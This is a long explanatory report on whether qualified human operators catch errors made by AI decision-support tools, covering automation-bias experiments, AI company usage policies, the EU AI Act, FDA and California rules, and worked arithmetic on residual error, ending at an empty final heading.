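# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI Decision-Support Tools: What Makes an Operator Qualified, and Whether Qualified Operators Catch AI Errors

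## AI decision-support tools and the people who check them

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a recommendation, score, label or draft to a person, who makes the final decision. Hospitals use these tools to read scans, police forces use them to estimate whether a suspect will offend again, and translation agencies use them to produce first drafts. In each case, a person should approve the output before anyone acts on it. A fully automated system, such as a bank's fraud filter that blocks card payments, acts before anyone reviews its decision.

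Companies and regulators often treat that last step as the safeguard. They accept that the tool will sometimes be wrong and rely on a qualified person to read its output and correct its mistakes.

### One mammogram, from input to decision

In breast screening, software can analyse a woman's mammogram (breast X-ray) and show the radiologist a suggested category from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Radiologists use this scale to sum up a mammogram in a single number. A 2 means a benign finding and a return to routine screening, while a 4 means a suspicious finding and normally leads to a biopsy. The radiologist looks at the images and the suggestion, then accepts the number or enters a different one. The number the radiologist signs determines what happens to the woman next.

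Suppose the software displays a 2 and the images contain a small tumour. If the radiologist changes the 2 to a 4, the error takes her a minute to correct. If she accepts the 2, the woman goes home reassured and the tumour grows undetected until the next screening round.

The radiologist here is the *operator*, the person who reads the tool's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the tool to use and assigns the operator. The arrangement has a *human in the loop* because a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A *qualified operator* is someone whom a rule or a deployer treats as competent to judge the output because of a licence, training, experience or a test, whether or not she is competent. The BI-RADS numbers are *specialised terminology*, which means words, codes, categories and scores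 whose exact meaning a profession or the tool's maker has fixed, so a person can read a 4 on the screen without knowing that the next step is a needle biopsy.

"Operator" is an awkward word because lawyers and AI companies also use it for firms. The EU's AI Act defines operators as the providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors of AI systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). A hospital that deploys an AI system is therefore an operator under the Act, but the radiologist it employs is not. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word for those who build products on its programming interface, and distinguishes them from the products' end users (Askell and Carlsmith, *Claude's Constitution*). The radiologist would be a user in Anthropic's terms.

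The older sense of "operator" comes from control rooms, where it means the person at the panel, and that sense is the one that matters here. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, keeps to this sense but defines the operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. Whether real operators have that training or authority is disputed, so it seems better to leave both out of the definition.

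### How much of the decision the person makes

"Human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the human as an oracle, which in computability theory is a black box that a program can consult during a calculation. It sorts the arrangements by how many of these consultations are "real queries", meaning that different answers can lead to different results.

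Chiodo and colleagues call a setup with no real queries trivial monitoring: the person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise change what it produces. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to take or leave. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, there is a single real query at the end (endpoint action). If driver and planner go back and forth about when to leave, where to stop and which roads to avoid, there are many real queries (involved interaction). Chiodo and colleagues also distinguish a human *on* the loop, who supervises and intervenes only when necessary, from a human *out of* the loop.

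The mammogram case is an endpoint action because the radiologist's number is the result. If the software only let her approve or block its suggested 2, her role would be trivial monitoring. A vendor could truthfully advertise both versions as having a human in the loop.

The scheme describes how much influence the operator could have, but not how much she uses. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because it came from the system, the process has in effect become automated, even if she formally makes the decision and the software hasn't changed. It advises deployers to presume that a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly.

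### The errors and how to count them

*Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead to a *commission error*, which is following a wrong recommendation, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. It can also lead to an *omission error*, which is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" where she meant "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it. The radiologist who accepts the wrong 2 makes a commission error. If the software also marks suspicious areas and she passes over a tumour because it isn't marked, she makes an omission error.

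People can also make the opposite error, a *wrongful override*, in which they replace a correct output with a wrong decision. For example, a driver rejects the satnav's detour and ends up at a closed bridge. Anyone who urges operators to be more suspicious of a tool should expect more wrongful overrides.

The *catch rate* is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the operator notices and corrects. If the tool gets ten mammograms wrong and the radiologist corrects six, her catch rate is 60 percent. *Residual error* is the share of final decisions that are wrong after human review, including both the tool's uncorrected errors and the operator's wrongful overrides. The catch rate is hard to measure at work because nobody has a list of the wrong outputs. Researchers therefore run *planted-error studies*, which deliberately include wrong AI outputs to see whether participants correct them.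 In one such study, wrong suggestions markedly lowered the accuracy of 27 radiologists reading mammograms.

### Bainbridge's irony

Concern about this safeguard long predates current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working.

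Bainbridge described three demands that monitoring places on an operator. First, the operator has to keep watching, but vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, she noted, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Second, the operator has to know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes special training or special displays. Third, the operator has to keep up with a computer that weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if the designers brought in the computer because human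 judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the human's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

Some of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply well to radiologists. Her operators watched a continuous process that might run for a very long time without a fault, whereas a radiologist gets one case at a time and must enter something for each. The last step of the argument also assumes that the machine is the better judge, and a radiologist who outperforms the software has good reason to overrule it. The point about attention still seems to apply, though, because a tool that is right 95 times in 100 rarely gives the radiologist an error to catch.

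Bainbridge also argued that people develop knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and getting feedback on the results, so people who only monitor stop acquiring it. The first generation of monitors can rely on skills they gained by doing the work by hand, but their successors will not have those skills.

### The cockpit experiments of the 1990s

Bainbridge's paper was mostly argument. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick of NASA, tested the matter in simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment that allows the cleanest comparison.

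Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

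The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41 percent), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3 percent). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65 percent accuracy on these events, but the reported average works out to 59 percent.) When the aid gave wrong instructions, the aided students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, about 65 percent, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. One participant followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

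But the aided group did better overall. The averages for each kind of event are below. The figure for unaided students on the last kind is their total minus their other figures.

| Kind of event | Number | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
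| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped its users on about eleven events and hurt them on about six, so by a simple count it was worth having. But it also made people much worse at handling the events where the aid failed, which are the ones that call for a human check. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the aid fails and how serious the failures are. A simple count cannot settle this because it gives an engine fire the same weight as a waypoint.

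The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Their general distrust evidently did not make them check the gauges in specific cases. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a co-pilot made no difference, though the co-pilots also had many multiplication problems to solve. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling participants that they must verify made no difference either. Explaining omission and commission errors to participants beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

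Qualified operators, like students, can fail to check an automated alert even when they know it is not enough to act on. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots on simulated flights received an alert for an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

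Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that when pilots familiar with computerised cockpits described how they had made decisions in simulator flights, they were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. An operator's sincere statement that she checked is therefore weak evidence that she did. Making pilots accountable for their performance during the experiment had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding comes from a post hoc analysis, and those pilots may simply be more careful.

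### Automation bias with current AI

These experiments used simple alerting systems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis produced with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools. It cites evidence from AI-assisted decision-making, including medical diagnosis, and reports that evidence on tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It also notes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is, so no single figure from a cockpit or a clinic will apply to every other setting.

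In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort result is probably more useful to a deployer. An operator who can accept a suggestion with one click but must fill in a form to disagree has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the case.

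Bengio and colleagues also report a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6 percent some months after AI support was introduced. They call for more studies before anyone relies on this one, but the result fits Bainbridge's prediction that an operator who is fully qualified when a tool is introduced can become less so later.

### Competence, noticing and the power to act

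A person in the loop protects anyone only if that person is competent to judge the tool's output, notices when it is wrong, and can then act on it.

People often check that an operator is competent, then assume the operator will notice errors and be able to act on them. A licence or training certificate is evidence of competence that a deployer can keep on file. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were competent by any ordinary standard and could have left it running, but they didn't notice that the aid was wrong. Chiodo and colleagues cite a list of conditions for effective oversight, drawn up by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the task. The list doesn't include noticing errors as a separate condition, though one could read it into "understanding".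 The cockpit results suggest that it should be separate, because the students missed errors even though they understood that the gauges were right and the aid might not be.

The answer to the third question depends partly on whether the software lets the operator enter a different answer, and partly on the workplace. A radiologist who spots the tumour despite the tool's suggested rating of 2 still needs time to look again and an employer who will not hold the disagreement against her.

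## Who counts as a qualified operator under company rules and law

Company policies and laws set very different conditions for the person who reviews an AI output. Suppose a health insurer's software recommends refusing to pay for a patient's back operation as medically unnecessary. A claims clerk with ten years' experience and no medical licence reads the recommendation and approves the refusal. She meets the requirement in OpenAI's usage policy, which is only that a human review such a decision, but California law bars her from making it. She might qualify under Anthropic's policy if the law where she works doesn't reserve the decision for a clinician.

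The company rules are contract terms that a business must accept to build on a company's model. The company can cut off a business's access for breaking them. These rules matter partly because they are already in force, while the main European rules on human oversight are not.

### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

Under Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September 2023, if a business used the company's models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice, "a qualified professional in that field" had to review the content before it reached them. Anthropic didn't define the phrase. Its meaning is clear enough in law and medicine, where professionals are licensed, but less clear in financial advice, where brokers, accountants and bank sales staff might all claim to qualify. The policy banned automated decisions about loans, jobs and housing outright.

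Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, still required review by a qualified professional, but for many more uses. The list of high-risk uses grew to seven: legal, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and media content that a business generates and publishes automatically. The rule now covered decisions about individuals as well as advice to them. Businesses could not automate loan approvals, CV screening or housing decisions under the 2023 policy, but the 2024 policy allowed them to use AI for these decisions with a qualified professional in the loop.

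Anthropic said in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that it introduced the new requirements because some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and "require specialized expertise". That fairly describes a diagnosis, but several areas on the list have no matching profession. Choosing tenants, for example, has no generally recognised qualification, so it is hard to know who in a landlord's office would be the "qualified professional in that field".

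Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then changed the rule's scope so that, from 15 September 2025, the requirements would apply when a model's outputs were consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses. The clause still required a qualified professional to review advice, recommendations and "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", according to ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a third-party record from March 2026.

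The announcement and the clause are hard to reconcile. CV-screening software shows its ranking to recruiters, not applicants, so its output isn't consumer-facing in any ordinary sense, yet it directly affects applicants. An employer could have concluded from the announcement that the rule didn't apply to it, and from the clause that it did.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, the date shown at the top of the policy. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced that date on 8 October, and *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 12 November that the new rules were in force.

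Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now defines a qualified person as "someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", who also holds a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. This person must "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it.

The 2026 wording is looser than the 2023 wording in that the reviewer no longer has to be a professional and can have experience instead of training, which is why the claims clerk may qualify. It is also stricter, because the reviewer must be able to evaluate the output. A dermatologist is a qualified professional in medicine, so a lenient reader of the 2023 policy might have let him approve a mammogram's BI-RADS category. Under the 2026 wording he would have to be able to judge the mammogram, which seems a better test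 than whether he belongs to the right profession.

However, Anthropic lets the business decide who is qualified. The policy sets no minimum for training, experience or time spent on each case, and it doesn't define "meaningfully". A business that decided its clerk was experienced enough would not have to show how it reached that view.

Anthropic would also have trouble detecting a violation. It monitors use of its models, and Rijo points out that it can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version of the rules referred to learning of one. But this monitoring covers the model's inputs and outputs, and the review happens afterwards, in the insurer's office. A refusal that a spinal surgeon studied for twenty minutes would probably look the same to Anthropic as one that the clerk approved in four seconds.

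The 2026 text also changes who is responsible for mistakes. In 2023 and 2024, the policy made the business responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the information. Now the qualified person "remains responsible" for what is delivered or decided. Anthropic may have meant this to make reviewers take the job seriously, though it also affects liability, which is itself a motive for such rules. The responsibility is reasonable for a doctor who controls her own time, but harder on a clerk whose employer sets the pace of her work.

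### What the 2026 policy leaves out of review

Anthropic now lists eleven areas in which a recommendation counts as high-risk: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The list no longer includes automatically published media content. The policy also no longer distinguishes between consumer-facing and business outputs, and instead excludes business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. The CV-screening software now clearly counts as high-risk, because the list explicitly includes screening and ranking candidates.

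The rule also excludes internal summaries and analysis, unless they are themselves the recommendation that someone delivers, and this exclusion is harder to assess. A doctor might ask the model to condense a patient's 200-page record and then prescribe a drug based on the summary. If the summary leaves out an allergy to that drug, the doctor's decision is wrong, but the model made no recommendation and the policy didn't require anyone to check the summary against the record. A rule that covered every summary would be unworkable, because office workers ask for them all day. Still, the doctor makes the same kind of omission error as the cockpit students, even though she makes the decision herself.

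The policy also has an exemption for good news. Where the law permits it, a business can act without human review on a recommendation that is "wholly favorable to the individual" in four circumstances:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service.

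An approval that is partial, conditional or for a reduced amount doesn't count as wholly favourable. Other legal duties, such as disclosure, may still apply.

In the back-operation case, then, the insurer's software could approve the surgery by itself, and the reviewer would see only the refusals. Anthropic describes its high-risk requirements as a protection for individuals, and the exemption fits that purpose because a wrong refusal hurts the patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. At least one professional, the clinician who ordered the operation, has also already judged it. The exemption also leaves reviewers more time for cases where a mistake would hurt someone.

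The rule doesn't require a qualified person to review exempt approvals, so it catches none of the wrong ones, and some of these hurt the person approved. For example, a benefits office that has overpaid a claimant for two years may ask for the money back. Anthropic seems to have considered this kind of harm for loans, which can hurt borrowers who can't repay them, because a lender still needs a qualified person to approve one.

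Anthropic's policy treats machinery quite differently. When a model controls hardware that could injure someone, a qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this human is on the loop. Any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose that keep the equipment safe must also come from the equipment itself or from a controller that works independently of the model. A speed limiter can therefore reduce the danger if a robot arm's supervisor is inattentive. The policy has no comparable safeguard for an inattentive reviewer of a diagnosis, perhaps because nobody knows how to build one.

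For criminal justice, no reviewer is good enough. The policy prohibits using the models to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute, sentence or release anyone, and an experienced judge reading every output would not change that. (Anthropic can agree different terms with some government customers.)

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, contain two separate rules. The first prohibits building or offering a tool that gives other people tailored advice that requires a licence, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The second prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas include housing, employment, education, credit, insurance, medicine, law, migration and essential government services.

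OpenAI's policy is, oddly, stricter about advice than about decisions. A company that builds a chatbot to advise tenants on fighting an eviction has to involve a lawyer, while a landlord whose software recommends which tenants to evict only needs a human to review the recommendation, and the policy doesn't require that person to have any qualifications. OpenAI adds that its rules don't replace legal requirements or professional duties, so the landlord must still follow housing law.

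The advice rule is less strict than it appears, because "appropriate involvement" could mean several things. A lawyer might read every answer before the tenant sees it, or she might have approved a set of template answers a year ago and not looked since. The second arrangement would involve a lawyer without putting a human in the loop. Anthropic's wording rules that out by requiring review before delivery.

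OpenAI's rule on decisions is broader than Anthropic's in one respect. It covers any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, with no exemption for favourable outcomes. An insurer that used an OpenAI model would apparently need someone to look at approvals as well as refusals, though that person could be the clerk.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, bars automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" if they are made without "human supervision" in high-risk domains such as employment, healthcare, finance and housing. Like Anthropic's policy, it covers decisions that go against the person. But supervision is a weaker requirement than review. A manager who checks a dashboard once a day supervises the software in some sense, without having to look at any individual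 refusal. Google's policy sets no qualifications for the supervisor.

Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (April 2025) forbids decisions without "appropriate human oversight" where the application may have a consequential impact on someone's legal or financial position, employment or life opportunities, or may cause physical or psychological harm. Customers whose systems act with little or no human intervention must give people adequate controls to monitor the system, detect anomalies and intervene. The Code also requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously". This is the only testing duty in the four companies' rules on oversight, and it applies to the application. A careful customer might conclude that an application with a human reviewer is only properly tested if the reviewer is part of the test, but the Code doesn't mention this.

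A company that sells one model to hospitals, landlords and tax offices has a reasonable excuse for this vagueness, because it can't write a separate competence standard for each. It can expect its customers to know their own field and the law that applies to it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Article 26(2)). High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and those built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

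Article 26(2) requires a business to support its reviewer, but none of the four companies does. A radiologist who wants ten more minutes with a mammogram could in principle cite the article, although the Act doesn't define support and it might not include extra time.

Article 14(4) requires that overseers be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These requirements apply to the system's design and the information supplied with it. The Act doesn't require the provider to show that overseers actually detect anomalies.

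Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list, because Skitka's briefing on the two kinds of error reduced only one of them. A deployer could cover this item with one slide in a training session and gain little from it.

The EU AI Act doesn't define "competence". Its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) connect competence with an adequate level of AI literacy, the subject of Article 4. The original Article 4, which applied from 2 February 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems. They had to consider the staff's knowledge, experience, education and training, and the context in which they would use the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and having the Commission and member states encourage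 AI literacy instead. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then amended the article. The original duty covered every AI system, including office chatbots, and required no examination or certificate, so meeting it did little to show whether a particular person could judge a particular output.

The same regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems. For the listed uses, it moved the start date of Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, which would normally include mammogram software, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A European hospital that deploys such software today therefore has no duty under Article 26(2) to assign a competent radiologist to it, though medical law and the hospital's insurers probably impose their own requirements.

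The Act's most concrete rule about reviewers, Article 14(5), applies to remote biometric identification, where a system compares a face or another bodily feature with a database to identify someone. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in her passport. EU or national law can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage, if the rule would be disproportionate there.

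Whether a second person helps depends on how the two work. The co-pilots in Skitka's study didn't help, but they flew as a pair. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests that each person should reach a view without relying on the other. Both would still start from the same suggested match, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

### The FDA's test of whether a doctor can check the basis

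The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on the tool rather than the operator. It looks at whether the tool gives a health professional enough information to judge it.

In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional or give her recommendations. Finally, she must be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them to diagnose or choose a treatment. The FDA's guidance of January 2026 explains how the agency applies these criteria.

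The guidance excludes time-critical uses under criterion 4. A nurse who has ninety seconds to respond to an alarm has no time to review the basis for it, so a tool that warns of imminent cardiac arrest remains a medical device even if it shows the basis for its warning. The FDA also expects recommendations to rest on inputs whose meaning the user understands. A doctor can check advice to lower a dose if it is based on the patient's age, weight and kidney function, but she can't do much to check advice based on a vendor's "instability index" if nobody has told her what goes into it.

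Of the rules discussed here, criterion 4 deals most directly with the possibility that a competent person may be unable to judge an output. Under it, even a highly qualified cardiologist can't serve as the safeguard for a tool that gives her nothing to check or no time to check it. The company policies instead treat qualification as a property of the reviewer.

Software that meets all four criteria is not legally a device, so the FDA doesn't review it before it goes on sale. The doctor's ability to check the basis for a recommendation replaces the agency's review. But criterion 4 concerns what the software is intended to let the doctor do, and she may not check the basis even when she can. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine didn't review the supporting information they had. A cockpit alert with that much information would do fairly well on the "basis" part of criterion 4, although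 it would fail the part about time.

The mammogram software from the first section analyses images, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device whether or not it meets criterion 4.

### A clinician who knows the specific condition

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers almost exactly the case of the refused back operation. It applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other algorithms to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may make that decision.

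The clerk does not qualify, because she has no licence. Whether a doctor from the wrong specialty qualifies depends on how the sentence is read. If the phrase about competence applies to everyone, a dermatologist would have to show some understanding of spinal surgery before he could refuse it. If it applies only to the other health professionals, any licensed physician would qualify. The first reading fits the purpose of the law better, since it would be strange to demand more of a physiotherapist than of a dermatologist when the decision is about spinal surgery.

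SB 1120 also requires the reviewing clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A reviewer who reads only the software's output would break the law, however expert she is. No company policy contains a similar requirement. It seems sensible, because the output alone will seldom show that the software overlooked something in the record.

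As with Anthropic's exemption, the protection applies in only one direction. The ban covers denials, delays and modifications of care, so an insurer can let software approve care without violating the ban.

Other states have relied on the licence alone. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes a 2025 Illinois law that bars AI from making independent treatment recommendations or generating therapy plans without direct oversight from a clinician. Nevada and Utah have also prohibited or strictly regulated AI therapy.

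### What each rule accepts as proof

The table groups the rules by the evidence that would satisfy them. "Training on the tool" means instruction in how the software works and where it fails, not training in medicine or law.

| Rule | Licence | Training or experience in the field | Training on the tool | Authority over the output | Measured performance of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high-risk recommendations | Where the law requires one | Required; either will do | No | Required | No |
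| OpenAI, tailored advice | Required | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, high-stakes actions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | No | Controls to intervene, for autonomous systems | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | No | "Competence" | "Training", plus an understanding of the system | Required | No |
| FDA, criterion 4 | Assumes a health professional | No | No, but the tool must show its basis | Assumed | No |
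| California SB 1120 | Required | Competence in the specific clinical issue | No | Required | No |

A licence is the easiest of these to prove. An insurer can look up a doctor's registration in a minute, and a court can do the same years later. The registration shows that she once met a general standard in her profession, usually before the software existed. US health regulations on machine translation likewise depend on a "qualified human translator". Experience is harder to verify and may be more informative to a deployer, but only if it is relevant, and the clerk might have spent those ten years approving whatever came up on the screen.

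Only the AI Act comes close to requiring training on the tool, and the lack of such a requirement in the others looks like a real gap. For example, mammogram software might perform badly on women with breast implants. A radiologist with a flawless record could be unaware of this, and would then trust the software equally on every patient. Her licence, specialty and authority to change the software's output wouldn't prevent that.

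No rule in the table requires anyone to test whether the reviewer notices errors. An insurer could meet every rule that applies to it with a doctor who has never disagreed with the software, and it wouldn't have to find out whether the software is excellent or she has stopped checking its output. Testing her would be awkward, because the insurer would need cases in which it knew the output was wrong, and it might have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. But an organisation that processes thousands of claims a week could run a small test with a few dozen planted errors.

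Two American rules not in the table come closer to testing whether operators catch AI errors. For some kinds of image-analysis software, FDA regulations require the manufacturer to show that readers perform better with the device than without it. This measures people and software together, but only for the readers in the manufacturer's study. Readers can also improve overall and still miss many of the software's errors, as the cockpit students did.

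The other rule concerns mammography itself. US regulations require a radiologist to read at least 240 mammograms under supervision before qualifying and to average about 40 a month afterwards. Her clinic must also follow up positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results and analyse each radiologist's outcomes at least once a year. These reviews measure performance, and they were required long before the current software existed. They could show that a radiologist sends too many healthy women for biopsy, and they can identify missed cancers when the clinic later learns of them. To find out whether she missed a tumour because the software displayed a 2, the clinic would also have to record what the software suggested.

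## The argument for relying on a qualified operator, with its arithmetic

Rules about who may review an AI output rest on an argument that their drafters rarely write out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. The tool is sometimes wrong.
2. The operator can recognise a wrong output if she examines it.
3. She does examine it.
4. She has the time and authority to change it.
5. The answer she enters instead is right.

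Therefore the final decisions contain fewer errors than the tool's outputs did.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a radiologist could meet all five premises and still do more harm than good by changing suggestions that were right. The argument needs a sixth premise, that she nearly always leaves correct outputs alone. Deployers seldom mention this premise, perhaps because overriding a computer looks like diligence.

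Premises 2 to 5 also have to hold in the same case. Suppose that when the tool is wrong, each premise holds 88 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones do. The operator then corrects only about six in ten wrong outputs, because 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 is about 0.6. Her licence is evidence only for premises 2 and 5.

### How UK departments state the argument

The UK government requires its central departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools in a standard format. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives public scrutiny and accountability as the reasons. The format includes a field for human review, where departments tend to record the safeguard.

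One record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, covers a benefit for people whose health limits how much they can work. Claimants enter their medical conditions on an online form, and the tool looks for a match in a central list, as The Independent reported. An agent then reviews and decides the claim. According to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, the tool's matches are correct 87 percent of the time, and it has processed more than 780,000 cases since July 2020. If that rate held throughout, about 100,000 matches were wrong. A wrong match doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the match is only one thing the agent considers.

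GB News also reports the department's assurance that agents "do not simply accept the result provided by the solution", which states premise 3 as a fact. But according to Computer Weekly, the department acknowledges in its own risk assessment that the tool could make an agent's decision less meaningful if she simply accepts the suggestion. A count of how often agents correct a match would be better evidence than either statement.

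The Home Office makes a stronger claim for its asylum tool, which summarises interview transcripts for caseworkers. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister said the department had designed the tool on the "Human in the Loop" principle, so caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. A summary is not a decision, but it can mislead the caseworker by omission, like the medical summary that left out an allergy. She would have to read the transcript to catch the omission, and the summary is meant to save her that work.

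Another DWP tool scans incoming post for signs that a customer may be vulnerable. An analytics team assesses the tool's daily report before passing names on, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The team can remove someone who doesn't belong on the report, but even well-qualified members can't use it to find a vulnerable person the tool missed.

### What review does to 1,000 decisions

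Three rates determine how many errors remain after review: the tool's error rate *e*, the operator's catch rate *c*, and her wrongful-override rate *w*, the share of correct outputs she replaces with a wrong decision.

**residual error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w**

The first term counts the tool's errors that she lets through, and the second counts the errors that she adds.

If a tool is wrong in 5 percent of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. An operator who catches 60 percent of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2 percent of correct ones would correct 30 of those errors but introduce 19 new ones among the 950 correct outputs. The total would fall from 50 to 39, a smaller gain than the 60 percent catch rate might suggest. These rates are illustrative, and real ones vary a great deal with the tool and the task.

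Now suppose the vendor improves the tool until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, or 10 times in 1,000 outputs. The operator leaves 4 of those errors uncorrected and wrongly changes about 20 of the 990 correct outputs, so her review raises the total number of errors from 10 to about 24. Even if she caught all 10, the total would still rise to about 20.

Review reduces the number of errors only when *ec* is greater than *(1 − e)w*. This operator breaks even with a tool that is wrong about 3.2 percent of the time. With a tool that is wrong 13 percent of the time, as the DWP's matching tool apparently is, she would cut 130 errors per 1,000 cases to about 69. She is most useful with a poor tool, and if a vendor improves the tool, her review can start to add more errors than it removes, even though she works the same way as before.

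Like the count of the cockpit events, the formula gives every error the same weight. With the 1 percent tool, she prevents 6 errors and adds about 20, so review would still be worthwhile if each error she prevented were more than 3.3 times as harmful as each one she added. That could easily be true if she mostly catches missed tumours and mostly adds unnecessary biopsies. However, a radiologist can also change a correct 4 to a 2, and then the error she adds is a missed tumour.

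### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

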